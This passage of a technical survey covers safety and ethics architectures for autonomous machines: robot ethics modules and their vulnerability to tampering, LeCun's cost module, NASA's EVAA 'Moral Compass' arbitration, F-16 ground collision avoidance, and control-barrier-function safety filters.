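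In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), Winfield wrote that the benefits of ethical robots far outweighed the risks. He suggested that each robot contact a secure server for a cryptographic ticket before switching on its ethical functions. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), he wrote that encryption and authentication were feasible but would not stop determined hackers who were prepared to steal the keys. He now had serious doubts about putting ethical decisions into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars.

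Another weakness of the authentication scheme is that the robot carries on without its ethical functions if the check fails. An attacker could therefore disable the module by blocking the connection, without stealing anything. Stopping the robot when the check fails would be safer against this attack, but any network fault would then stop it too, possibly in the middle of a road.

In *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2018), Cave, Nyrup and colleagues pointed out that hackers and coding errors can also corrupt machines without ethical reasoning, so leaving it out does not solve the problem. They thought ethical reasoning might even make some systems more resilient. But they took seriously Vanderelst and Winfield's argument that it could be especially vulnerable, because it concentrates control of the robot's behaviour in a few rules. Neither side measured how hard such a module is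 to attack, and the experiment mainly shows how much harm a changed line can do.

### LeCun's cost module

In these designs, the judging module supplements a controller that already has its own goals. By contrast, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a system in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) in which one module, the cost module, supplies both the goals and the warnings. It outputs a single number that measures the machine's "discomfort", and the machine acts to keep this number low.

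The module adds a fixed part, the intrinsic cost (IC), to a learned part, the trainable cost or critic (TC):

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC(s) = Σ u_i · IC_i(s)

TC(s) = Σ v_j · TC_j(s)

Here s is a present or predicted state of the world, and u_i and v_j are weights. The fixed terms could penalise excessive force on the robot's body, dangerous heat, a low battery or human pain. LeCun insisted that neither learning nor outside modification should change this fixed part, because the machine's behaviour could then drift.

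The critic predicts future intrinsic costs. During training, it learns to reduce the squared difference between the cost it predicts from a stored state and the intrinsic cost recorded some time later. A robot's intrinsic cost might rise only when it falls into a trench, but the critic could learn to assign a high cost to the edge. The stored states can come from simulation as well as experience, so the robot could learn that trenches are dangerous without falling in, as long as its world model predicted the fall correctly.

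A module called the actor proposes a sequence of actions. The world model predicts the resulting states, and the cost module adds up their costs. The actor then receives the gradient, which shows how a small change in each action would change the total cost. This is more informative than a score or a veto because it indicates which way to adjust the plan. The actor improves the sequence, carries out the first action or first few, and plans again.

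LeCun's module, like Albus's, scores plans but cannot forbid them. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints among the sources of discomfort. A violation therefore raises a plan's discomfort score, but a planner could still choose that plan if every alternative scored higher.

The fixed part's influence can also change, because a separate module, the configurator, sets the weights for each task. As with the Lancaster excavator's safety weight, a low enough weight on danger can send the robot past the trench even though the danger term itself has not changed. Meta AI acknowledged that there were still open questions about how to build and train the configurator and exactly how to train the critic.

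LeCun also describes a fast, reactive mode in which a learned policy turns the perceived state directly into an action, without first predicting the outcome or calculating its cost. The policy may have learned from earlier careful planning, but nothing checks its output in a new situation.

Choosing the intrinsic costs is also difficult. LeCun expected that suitable costs could make such machines controllable and even empathetic. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a detailed critique, accepts that the architecture might produce such machines, but only after someone solves a hard problem in designing the intrinsic cost module. A sensor can measure heat or battery charge directly, but it is much less clear what fixed formula would recognise human pain in the abstract states that a learned world model produces.

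### What researchers had built by 2026

Researchers have built working versions of the world model and parts of the critic. The world models use LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract representation of the future instead of every pixel. *Traj-LeWM* (2026) cites V-JEPA 2-AC, a JEPA model that plans robot movements towards a goal given as an image.

These planners usually use a much simpler cost function than the one LeCun described. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), the basic version is the mean squared difference between the representations of the goal image and the predicted final state. Such a cost function has no term for danger along the way. If a robot's goal were a picture of the tool store, a route along the edge of a trench would score the same as a detour around it, provided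 both were predicted to end at the store.

Some newer planners learn a better cost function. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) shapes the representation so that distance reflects the remaining cost of reaching the goal, much as LeCun's critic does. *Traj-LeWM* adds a learned cost for the whole predicted path, so it could in principle tell the two routes apart. Both costs still serve to reach a goal, and neither is a fixed measure of harm.

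LeCun still argues for separating proposals from evaluation. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) describes an intelligent machine as needing one component to search for solutions and another to check them. Its examples of checks are whether an equation has been solved and whether a path is the shortest, not whether an action is safe.

The barrier term in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) is a closer match to a safety term. The paper trains it together with reward and value terms and a JEPA world model. Like a safety filter, a barrier can set a limit rather than only discourage an action, as a cost does. But this barrier is learned, whereas LeCun wanted the protective part of the system to be something learning could not change. The barrier may not mark a trench as unsafe if the training data contain no trenches.

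## NASA's aircraft architecture with a "Moral Compass"

An aircraft may need separate safety monitors for terrain, air traffic and restricted airspace, and two of them can call for opposite turns at the same time. In NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), each monitor computes a score for how bad the consequences would be if it did not get control. A component called the Moral Compass then gives control of the aircraft to the monitor with the highest score. The Moral Compass only compares scores, so the moral judgements are in the rules people write for computing them.

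EVAA extends an older method, run-time assurance.

### A trusted backup for an untrusted controller

*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, traces this method to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues proposed for control systems in 1998. Lui Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001 and described it as "using simplicity to control complexity". A high-performance controller runs the machine most of the time. If it misbehaves, a switch transfers control to a second controller that may perform less well but that engineers have good reason to trust.

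Run-time assurance suits aviation because of how regulators certify software. Developers normally have to show during design that every component meets its safety requirements, which is very hard for a neural network or a commercial product whose source code is unavailable. Run-time assurance allows an aircraft to use such a component if the parts around it can keep the aircraft safe. Those parts must meet the level of assurance that the component would otherwise have needed. Developers still have to do the hard certification work, but for less software, and they can update the unproven component later with less recertification.

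ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a standard for this method, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The revised version, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), describes five parts:

- The complex function is the unproven part, such as a learned autopilot.
- The input manager checks incoming data before the trusted parts use them.
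- The safety monitor looks for signs that the aircraft is about to become unsafe.
- One or more recovery functions can keep the aircraft safe or bring it back to normal operation.
- The switch passes on commands from exactly one source at a time, which the safety monitor selects.

The monitor uses two boundaries. The outer one is the limit of safe operation, and if the aircraft crosses it, the run-time assurance system has failed. The inner one is the trigger threshold, where a recovery function takes over. The gap between them must leave enough time to detect the problem, switch controllers and complete the recovery. Once the aircraft is back inside the threshold, the monitor can return control to the complex function. ASTM also advises designers to prevent rapid switching back and forth, and warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function.

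Designers must work out the conditions in which this protection applies:

D_RTA = D_RF ∩ D_M

D_M is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor can detect the danger, and D_RF is the set in which at least one recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The system covers only the conditions in both sets. Suppose a drone's only recovery function is a parachute that needs 60 metres to open. Even if its monitor works at any height, the drone has no coverage below 60 metres, so the designer must either add a recovery function for low flight or prohibit flight below that height.

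### The F-16's ground collision system

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a simple case, with one monitor that guards against one hazard. The Air Force Research Laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it to stop pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

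ASTM's standard includes ground collision avoidance as an example in which the pilot is the unproven part. A pilot is licensed, but on rare occasions may be disoriented or unconscious. Edwards AFB, where the Air Force tested the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), describes a trainee who blacked out under high g-forces and survived because the system flew his aircraft away from the ground.

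The system uses GPS and a digital terrain database to compare the aircraft's predicted path with the ground ahead, as the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology* explains. It warns the pilot and, if the pilot does not react, locks the controls, performs a recovery manoeuvre and returns control.

A rough calculation shows how late the system can act. Suppose a fighter is diving at 200 metres per second, at an angle of 30 degrees, over flat ground. If it pulls up with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, it follows an arc with a radius of 200² / 40 = 1,000 metres and loses about 134 metres before it is level. A half-second delay before the pull-up adds another 50 metres. If the designers want at least 50 metres of clearance, they set the outer boundary at 50 metres above the ground and the trigger threshold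 at 234 metres, which the fighter reaches just over two seconds before it would hit the ground.

Doubling the threshold to 468 metres would add a margin for error, but the system would then take control from a pilot who intended to pull out at 300 metres. The developers treated such interventions as a serious fault, because F-16 pilots fly low on purpose. "Do not impede the pilot" was a design goal alongside avoiding collisions.

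The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014. On 2 December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary credited it with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports the same figures. The company was announcing a sale, but an earlier count in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* is only one pilot and one aircraft lower. The laboratory estimates the system can prevent 98 per cent of fatal F-16 crashes into terrain.

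These saves are stronger evidence than any test result in this field because they happened on real flights and the pilots had not planned them. But they don't show how often the system failed to prevent a crash or took control unnecessarily. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin fitting it to two more types of aircraft.

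### One monitor for each hazard

An aircraft without a pilot needs protection from other hazards besides hitting the ground. NASA's team, led by Mark Skoog, who had worked on Auto GCAS, did not write a single large monitor to cover every hazard. In an interview for Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Skoog said that such a monitor would become as hard to certify as an artificial intelligence system, which would defeat its purpose.

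NASA's team gave each monitor a single safety function, a rule that already appears in Skoog's early slides, *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy*. Skoog compared this to a pilot's scan, which checks the ground, then the traffic, and so on. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog argue that several simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify than one complex monitor. They list monitors for terrain, other aircraft, obstacles and the edges of permitted airspace, among others. A separate forced-landing function searches for a safe place to land.

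Each collision monitor estimates the aircraft's state and the position of the threat, predicts where each of several escape manoeuvres would lead, and then calculates how long it can wait before acting. In NASA's simulator, for example, the display for a light aircraft in the Sierra Nevada showed that the aircraft could clear the terrain by turning left, but not by turning right or flying straight ahead.

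By 2021 the team was using the same code to avoid aircraft, terrain, obstacles and airspace boundaries. EVAA could not yet avoid bad weather, but Skoog estimated that the team could add weather avoidance to the simulator in under four weeks, using another group's weather data. Shared code leaves less to verify, but it weakens the case for separate monitors because one bug could affect several of them at once.

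The monitors request a manoeuvre, such as a climbing left turn, but do not move the control surfaces themselves. A coupler translates the request into commands for the aircraft's existing autopilot. To adapt EVAA to another type of aircraft, engineers mainly need a new coupler and a model of how that aircraft manoeuvres.

### How the Moral Compass chooses

Separate monitors can issue conflicting commands. Skoog gave the example of an aircraft whose traffic monitor turns it away from another aircraft and towards rocks, while its terrain monitor turns it back. EVAA therefore needs a chain of command to determine which monitor controls the aircraft.

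A monitor that predicts a violation of its boundary sends the details to a shared set of "rules of behavior" and gets back a consequence score. The score measures the harm to expect if the monitor does not get control. The monitor passes this score and its requested manoeuvre to the Moral Compass, which applies one rule:

control goes to the module i with the highest C_i

where C_i is the consequence of refusing control to module i. Choosing the highest score means accepting the less serious harm. Skoog compared it to a driver who sees a cat in the road and has a cliff beside it. Leaving the road has a much higher consequence than hitting the cat, so the driver stays on the road.

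In Hook and Skoog's diagram, the mission planner's guidance also comes with a number for its consequence, so a monitor that detects a minor problem need not interrupt an important task. Designers have to be careful about what sets that number, because if the unproven planner could set it, a fault in the planner could keep every monitor from taking over.

According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, EVAA puts human safety first, avoiding damage to property second, and the mission third. EVAA may therefore let an unpiloted aircraft crash to avoid hitting a piloted one.

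### Terrain on one side, traffic on the other

Suppose a delivery drone is flying along a valley with a ridge on its right, and a light aircraft with two people on board approaches from the left. The scores below are illustrative, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Module | Harm if it does not get control | Score | Requested manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission planner | Late delivery | 5 | Straight ahead |
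| Airspace monitor | Short flight through a restricted zone | 20 | Turn left |
| Terrain monitor | Loss of the drone | 40 | Turn left |
| Traffic monitor | Deaths in the other aircraft | 90 | Turn right |

The Moral Compass gives control to the traffic monitor, and the drone turns right, towards the ridge. Suppose the ridge is 12 seconds away on the new course and the drone needs 5 seconds to turn away from it. If the other aircraft passes after 4 seconds, the traffic monitor's score drops, leaving the terrain monitor with the highest score, and the drone turns away with 3 seconds to spare. If the other aircraft takes 8 seconds to pass, only 4 seconds remain and the drone hits the ridge. Turning right is still the correct decision under NASA's priorities, because nobody dies.

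The answer could change if the drone were an air taxi with two passengers, because hitting the ridge would also kill people. If the rules scored every fatal accident at 90, the two monitors would tie. If the rules counted deaths, a mid-air collision that killed four might score 95 and a crash that killed two 90, and the air taxi would still turn towards the ridge.

If two monitors' scores tie or keep overtaking each other, the aircraft could turn one way and then the other, as Winfield's robot dithered between two endangered robots. ASTM's advice on rapid switching covers changes between the complex function and the recovery functions, but switching between two monitors is just as dangerous when each needs several seconds for its manoeuvre. One remedy would be to let the chosen monitor finish its manoeuvre unless another monitor's score is higher by a clear margin.

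### Checking the data behind the scores

All these scores depend on sensor data, and the Moral Compass cannot distinguish a real hazard from a faulty reading. In EVAA, an integrity manager does this. It has a broader role than the input manager in the ASTM standard and works in three ways.

Self-health checks look for components that have failed. Dynamic consistency checks compare independent measurements using a known model of how the aircraft behaves. For example, if the altimeter shows a steady climb of 5 metres per second while GPS shows a descent, at least one must be wrong, even though each reading is plausible on its own. The third part, an outer-loop integrity verifier, checks the behaviour of the whole system. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* lists the verifier's tasks as cross-checking boundaries, checking the persistence of monitors and checking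 the progress of the mission.

Hook and Skoog distinguish integrity from redundancy. A second identical GPS receiver adds redundancy, but interference could cause the same error in both. Comparing their readings with the altimeter's could reveal the error.

They also added a second switch to the architecture for when integrity degrades. One switch selects the normal mission route or an emergency route, and the other determines whether a monitor interrupts that route with a manoeuvre. This keeps the safety monitors working in an emergency. A drone gliding towards a forced landing, for example, could still swerve to avoid another aircraft.

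### Who writes the rules

NASA left the scores open. Skoog emphasised that the architecture is a framework for rules that a regulator, or whoever has authority over the place where the aircraft flies, would supply. Aviation Week's Graham Warwick gave the example of a drone that crosses the Oklahoma countryside and loads local rules on privacy and noise when it reaches Tulsa. When people raised concerns about NASA's test flights disturbing wild animals, Skoog replied that the team should build this into the rules too.

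To earn trust, developers would fly the aircraft through many hazardous situations, in simulation and in the air, and show that it obeyed the rules each time. Skoog compared this to a parent handing over the car keys once a teenager has shown good judgement. The comparison is too generous in one respect, because EVAA can only score hazards for which someone has written a monitor and a rule, whereas a teenager can recognise a situation that the rules did not foresee.

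Separating the rules from the software would let a regulator read EVAA's rules and object to them before the aircraft flew, whereas Albus's weights for fear and hope and the Lancaster excavator's safety weight were left to the designer or operator. But if an aircraft can load rules in flight, an attacker could try to replace them. In Vanderelst and Winfield's experiment, changing one line turned a helpful robot into an aggressive one. That result is relevant to EVAA because its rules of behaviour determine which monitor flies the aircraft.

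### Simulator tests and flights

According to Skoog's slides, the team began flight-testing the first version of EVAA on a small drone in May 2017, after finishing the code in March. In one demonstration, control passed between a waypoint follower, an airspace monitor and a ground collision monitor as the drone dealt with a no-fly zone and a 600-foot obstacle. The team had deliberately not integrated the monitors, to see how independent ones would interact. The slides list this as an accomplishment but give no number of runs or failures.

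A second, larger version followed in a joint project with the US Defense Department and the Federal Aviation Administration. The team planned to test it on the HQ-90, a drone of roughly 50 kilograms that takes off vertically and then flies on wings. They divided the work into four builds. In the first, EVAA only read the sensors. In the second, a person threw a switch to start an avoidance manoeuvre, so the team could measure how much space each manoeuvre needed. The third added automatic avoidance of terrain and other aircraft, and the fourth added the remaining monitors.

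California's stay-at-home order came as the team was preparing to fly the second build, and the pandemic kept them from completing the flight tests. They worked from home instead, with the EVAA hardware connected to X-Plane, a flight simulator. A person flew with a joystick, and EVAA took over when it detected a hazard. These tests used the real software and processor, but the simulator generated all the sensor signals, so the tests could not measure how well EVAA handles real sensor errors.

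NASA reported that, in test and analysis, the system avoided mid-air collisions at a rate "greatly exceeding" the standards then under consideration for small drones. In rural and wilderness areas, its forced-landing system was at least as safe as a human pilot with the aircraft in sight. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), the project's own report, says that EVAA resolved conflicts between simultaneous hazards and could exceed human capabilities in highly complex situations. NASA's account contains no collision rates, so it is difficult to judge how large the advantage was or how often the monitors conflicted. The project has since ended, though NASA had delivered the software to several other agencies, as Warwick reported in *DOD, FAA To Test Trusted Aircraft Autonomy Software*.

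Skoog later led Level 5 Autonomy Labs, which worked with the defence company Shield AI on a related design. It sits between Shield AI's mission software, Hivemind, and the aircraft's flight controls. Logan (2025), in *Resilient Shield*, describes three sets of flights that year:

| Month | Aircraft | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Cessna 170 | Simulated terrain conflict | "Pull Up" alerts |
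| August | Believer, a remote-controlled aircraft | Hivemind planned routes into simulated terrain | Ground collision monitor intervened and prevented impact |
| November | Bearhawk 5 | Four kinds of traffic conflict, and a combination of traffic and terrain | In the combined case, a left turn and climb avoided a collision |

The June flight tested only warnings, so the August flight test was the first of the three in which the system overrode the mission software. The November flights most closely resemble the problem that the Moral Compass has to solve. The four traffic conflicts were an overtaking aircraft, a head-on approach, a shallow crossing and a climb into another aircraft's path. In the combined test, the Bearhawk turned left and climbed to avoid both terrain and traffic on its right.

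This is the best flight evidence so far that a multi-monitor system can handle two physical hazards at once, but Logan does not explain how the system arbitrated between its monitors or how many times the team flew the manoeuvre. The traffic data came from ADS-B, through which aircraft broadcast their own positions, so the tests did not cover aircraft that do not broadcast. Shield AI planned to deal with those aircraft next and to make the system available to customers by mid-2026.

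### Where the highest score goes wrong

The highest-consequence rule prevents progress from offsetting danger, which could happen with Lancaster's weighted sums if the operator set a low safety weight. In EVAA, a monitor with a score of 40 takes priority over a late delivery with a score of 5, even if the delivery becomes twice as urgent. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling all of them also has no effect.

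The rule still works only if all the scores use the same scale, which is harder to ensure when several authorities write them. Suppose the national rules score the loss of a drone at 40, and a city scores noise over a school at 60 on its own scale. The drone would then crash into a hillside rather than fly over the school. NASA's order of priorities could prevent this if each category had its own range, for example 0 to 30 for nuisance and delay, 31 to 60 for property, and 61 to 100 for human life. A city could then adjust its noise score only within the lowest range.

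A consequence score may also leave out the probability of the harm. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a mid-air collision with a score of 90 and a 90 per cent chance of hitting a ridge with a score of 40, the expected harms are 4.5 and 36. The terrain monitor should get control based on expected harm, but the traffic monitor gets it if only the consequence scores are compared. Skoog's slides call the method "risk-based", and NASA mentions "weighing the odds of safety", so some versions may include probability in the score. The problem is also smaller because monitors that wait until a collision is imminent will rarely call for control over an unlikely one.

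The Moral Compass uses only the highest score, so it can also overlook several smaller harms. If three monitors each request a right turn with a score of 40 and a fourth requests a left turn with a score of 50, the aircraft turns left, avoiding one harm of 50 but accepting three of 40. This is reasonable if the 50 represents a death and each 40 represents property damage, but much less so if all four harms are of the same kind.

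A single inflated score can be worse than any of these. If a faulty sensor or a false position report indicates an aircraft that isn't there, the traffic monitor will request control with a score of 90, and the terrain monitor's 40 cannot override it. The drone could then hit the ridge while trying to avoid the nonexistent aircraft. Under a veto, a false alarm might ground the drone or stop a manoeuvre, but here it determines where the drone flies. The main protection is the integrity manager, whose persistence checks might reveal a monitor that keeps control for too long, but in the valley example the drone must turn away from the ridge within 7 seconds.

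The choice of a single winner can also miss a manoeuvre that would satisfy both monitors. Suppose the drone in the valley could climb as well as turn:

| Manoeuvre | Clears the ridge | Clears the other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Yes, by 300 metres | No |
| Turn right | No | Yes, by 400 metres |
| Climb straight ahead | Yes, by 50 metres | Yes, by 150 metres |

If each monitor requests the manoeuvre that gives it the widest margin, the terrain monitor requests a left turn and the traffic monitor a right turn. Neither requests the climb, the only manoeuvre that avoids both collisions, so the Moral Compass cannot choose it.

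ASTM's standard does not fully solve this problem. It requires an arbitrator whenever monitors might conflict, but does not prescribe a method. The coverage formula would count the valley as covered because the monitors can detect the danger and a safe recovery exists, even if the arbitrator would not select it. Under a separate requirement, the arbitrator must select the "appropriate" recovery. The standard also suggests that a system with several recovery functions could choose the one with the lowest-risk outcome. Such a system would score the possible manoeuvres instead of the alarms, and would choose the climb. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped write the revision, concluded that researchers should study arbitration between monitors in more detail.

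NASA may have been moving in this direction. In Skoog's diagram of the second version, one label beside the Moral Compass is "Non-Viable Maneuvers by Consequence". If each monitor sent a list of unacceptable manoeuvres, the compass could rule these out in order of consequence. In the valley, it would first remove the left turn, which has a consequence of 90, and then the right turn, which has a consequence of 40, leaving the climb. If the climb also led into the ridge, the compass would have to allow the loss of the drone, as under the original rule.

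The US Air Force instead combined ground and air collision avoidance in one integrated system for its fighters. Air Force Reserve Command calls the air collision part "ground-aware", so it should not propose an escape into a hillside. This works well for two hazards, but the two parts are no longer independent, and changing one means retesting it with the other. Skoog's second version of EVAA had eight monitors, so the same approach would require integrating and testing 28 pairs.

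## Safety filters and planners that adjust to each other

NASA's Moral Compass gives one monitor at a time full control of the aircraft. A safety filter interferes less, because the planner stays in charge and the filter changes each command only as far as safety requires. But an ordinary planner receives no information about these changes, so it may send the same unsafe command again a fraction of a second later. Several designs since 2018 try to fix this, and they differ in which part adjusts.

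### How a barrier function limits speed

The filter in the trench example uses a control barrier function. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. The robot's state x, which can include speed and heading as well as position, is in the safe set when h(x) is zero or more. The filter makes the smallest change to the planner's command that meets the barrier condition:

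dh/dt ≥ −α · h(x)

The barrier condition slows the robot as it approaches the boundary, at a pace set by the rate constant α. A filter that only kept h from falling below zero would do nothing until the robot reached the boundary, where the robot would have to stop instantly.

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall 1.5 metres away and must stay at least 0.5 metres from it. Then h is 1 metre and decreases at the robot's speed. If α is 1 per second, the robot may approach at no more than 1 metre per second. The filter reduces a planner's request for 2 metres per second to 1 metre per second, but leaves a request for 0.7 unchanged.

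If the robot's position estimate could be wrong by 0.4 metres, the filter has to assume the worst and subtract this from h. The limit then falls to 0.6 metres per second:

| Distance to wall | Speed limit, position known | Speed limit, position uncertain by 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.6 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.6 m/s |
| 0.9 m | 0.4 m/s | 0 |

If a robot starts 1.5 metres away, has an accurate position estimate and always drives at the limit, its margin shrinks to 37 centimetres after one second and 5 centimetres after three. It keeps getting closer to the boundary but does not cross it.

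This calculation assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If α were 3, the filter would permit 3 metres per second at the same spot. A robot that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 2.25 metres to stop from that speed, so it would hit the wall. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, therefore count h as a control barrier function only if, for every safe state, the robot has an available command that meets the condition. There is no general method for finding such a function, and limits on braking and steering make finding one harder.

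### Reachability and prediction

Reachability analysis takes those limits into account from the start. For each state, it computes the smallest clearance the robot would have if it did everything possible to avoid the hazard. The states where this value is zero or more form the largest possible safe set. If the value is negative, no command can keep the robot safe. In the wall example, a robot moving at 2 metres per second with the same brakes needs 1 metre to stop, so a reachability filter could wait until the robot was 1.5 metres from the wall before braking fully. The barrier filter with α = 1 would start slowing it at 2.5 metres.

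The drawback is the amount of computation. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the limit of the standard numerical method at about six continuous state variables. The method is also too slow to repeat whenever a robot sees new surroundings. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, Derajić (2026) trained neural networks on solutions computed in advance. These networks predict only how much to subtract from the measured distance to an obstacle, and the amount is never negative. A prediction error can therefore make the safe set too large, but can't extend it into an obstacle that the robot has detected.

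While the robot is moving, a predictive filter simulates each proposed command followed by a fallback, such as braking. It accepts the command only if the simulation ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. The filter doesn't need a map of the safe set, but with a poor fallback it will reject commands that a better one could have made safe.

### Stalls and repeated corrections

A safety filter can prevent a robot from reaching its goal. Suppose the goal is behind a long wall and the planner always steers straight toward the goal. The filter removes the part of the command that points into the wall, and the rest moves the robot sideways until it is directly opposite the goal. The whole command then points into the wall, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stops. If someone pushes the robot sideways, it returns to the same place. A round pillar is less likely to trap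 the robot, which stalls only if it approaches exactly head-on. Even then, the slightest disturbance sends it around one side.

Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, explain that a filter can keep a robot from its goal even if the planner alone would reach it from any starting point. The filter can add stall points, send the robot round in an endless loop or let it drift away without limit. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses these behaviours in detail. With an obstacle in the way, the best possible result is a single stall point that the robot easily leaves, as at the pillar, because a smooth control rule that sends the robot left from some positions and right from others does neither somewhere in between.

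Chen and colleagues address stalling by tuning the planner and the filter together before use. They adjust the planner's steering gains, the rate constant α and the weights that define the "smallest" change to a command. In simulated obstacle courses, this could eliminate the stall points that draw the robot in, and the robot still never left the safe set. The method is so far limited to systems with linear dynamics.

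Repeated corrections are another problem. When a reachability filter brakes at the last moment, the robot is briefly safe again, so the planner speeds up and the filter has to brake once more. Engineers call this chattering. It wastes time, and according to *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023), it can also cause a violation near the safety boundary, because the filter's guarantee depends on a model of the robot that may be inaccurate for such rapid changes. The paper's remedy is to make the filter look further ahead.

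Two robots can also deadlock if each one's filter keeps stopping it to let the other pass. In *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026) add a table of numbers that sets how much each robot yields to each of the others. They derive conditions on these numbers that rule out deadlock, and they test the method in simulation.

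### Widening the prediction around a person

People are harder to plan around than walls because a robot has to guess where they will go next. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, gave a small drone a measure of how far to trust its own guesses. The drone assumes that a person walks towards a known goal by the most direct route, and rates each possible step u with a score Q(u). The probability of a step is

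P(u) ∝ e^(β · Q(u))

where β is the drone's confidence in its model. If β is high, the drone expects the person to take almost exactly the best step. If β is near zero, every step is about equally likely, so the region where the person might soon be spreads out in all directions.

The drone keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them after every step. A simplified example has only two values, 10 and 0.05, and two possible steps, straight ahead and sideways, whose scores differ by 0.5. A sideways step has a probability of about 0.7 per cent if β is 10 and 49 per cent if β is 0.05. If the drone is 90 per cent sure of the high value and then sees a sideways step, its probability for the high value falls to 11 per cent, so a single unexpected step is enough to make it cautious. Older observations gradually lose weight, so its confidence can return.

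The planner rejects any point on a path where the probability of a collision is above 1 per cent. It also accounts for how far wind and inertia could carry the drone off its path.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared their method with a drone that was always highly confident and one that never was:

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three performed about equally well.
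- When people walked round a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance. Both of the others came closer to the person and took longer to arrive.
- When people headed for an unknown goal, all three kept similar distances, but the adaptive drone was several seconds faster.

The walks were recordings, so nobody could react to the drone. This matched the researchers' assumption that people ignore it, but the test could not show what happens when a person and a drone each try to avoid the other. The 1 per cent limit is also weaker than it seems, because it applies to each moment of a path and not to the whole path. The planner would accept a path with ten moments of 0.9 per cent risk each, although the total risk could be almost 9 per cent if the moments were independent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is optimistic,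 but argue that constant replanning partly makes up for this.

In this design, the planner adjusts to the prediction but has no effect on the prediction or the limit. If a crowded room left no path below the 1 per cent limit, the drone would have to wait.

### Relaxing the margin when the robot is stuck

Uncertainty about the robot's own position can block it just as completely. A robot 0.6 metres wide has 30 centimetres to spare on each side of a 1.2-metre doorway. If the filter adds 40 centimetres for position errors, the doorway is closed as far as the robot is concerned. van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, a master's thesis from Delft, addresses this with a method called CALM-CBF. It starts from an existing filter that tightens the barrier condition by a margin M:

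dh/dt − M ≥ −α · h

M = ε · (L₁ + L₂ · ‖u‖)

Here ε is the largest possible position error, and ‖u‖ is the size of the command, which for this robot is its speed. L₁ and L₂ measure how sharply the terms of the barrier condition change with position. The existing filter uses their largest values anywhere on the map. CALM-CBF changes this in three ways.

1. The error bound ε depends on the robot's location. It is small where several position sensors cover the area and large where few do.
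2. The filter divides the map into cells and takes L₁ and L₂ only from cells that the robot could reach within two control steps. It can also ignore the highest values in each cell, for example by using the 90th percentile instead of the maximum.
3. A supervisor chooses the percentile. If the robot is making little progress and is close to an obstacle, the supervisor moves down a level, which means a lower percentile and a lower speed limit. When the robot is moving well and has more clearance, it moves back up.

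Van Dolderen tested the method in simulation on a course of six narrow gaps and on one cluttered with obstacles. The measure was how much wider than the robot a gap had to be before the filter would let it through, averaged over three runs:

| Filter | Extra width, narrow gaps | Extra width, clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case margin everywhere | 0.97 m | 1.08 m |
| Local error bound only | 0.45 m | 0.41 m |
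| Full CALM-CBF | 0.34 m | 0.34 m |

The full method reduced the extra width by 65.2 per cent on the first course and 68.5 per cent on the second, without any collisions. The local error bound accounted for more than four-fifths of the reduction. The last few centimetres of the reduction still mattered, because the robots with the other two filters got stuck before reaching the goal. The narrowest gap on the first course also had an extra width of 0.34 metres, so the method might have managed a tighter one.

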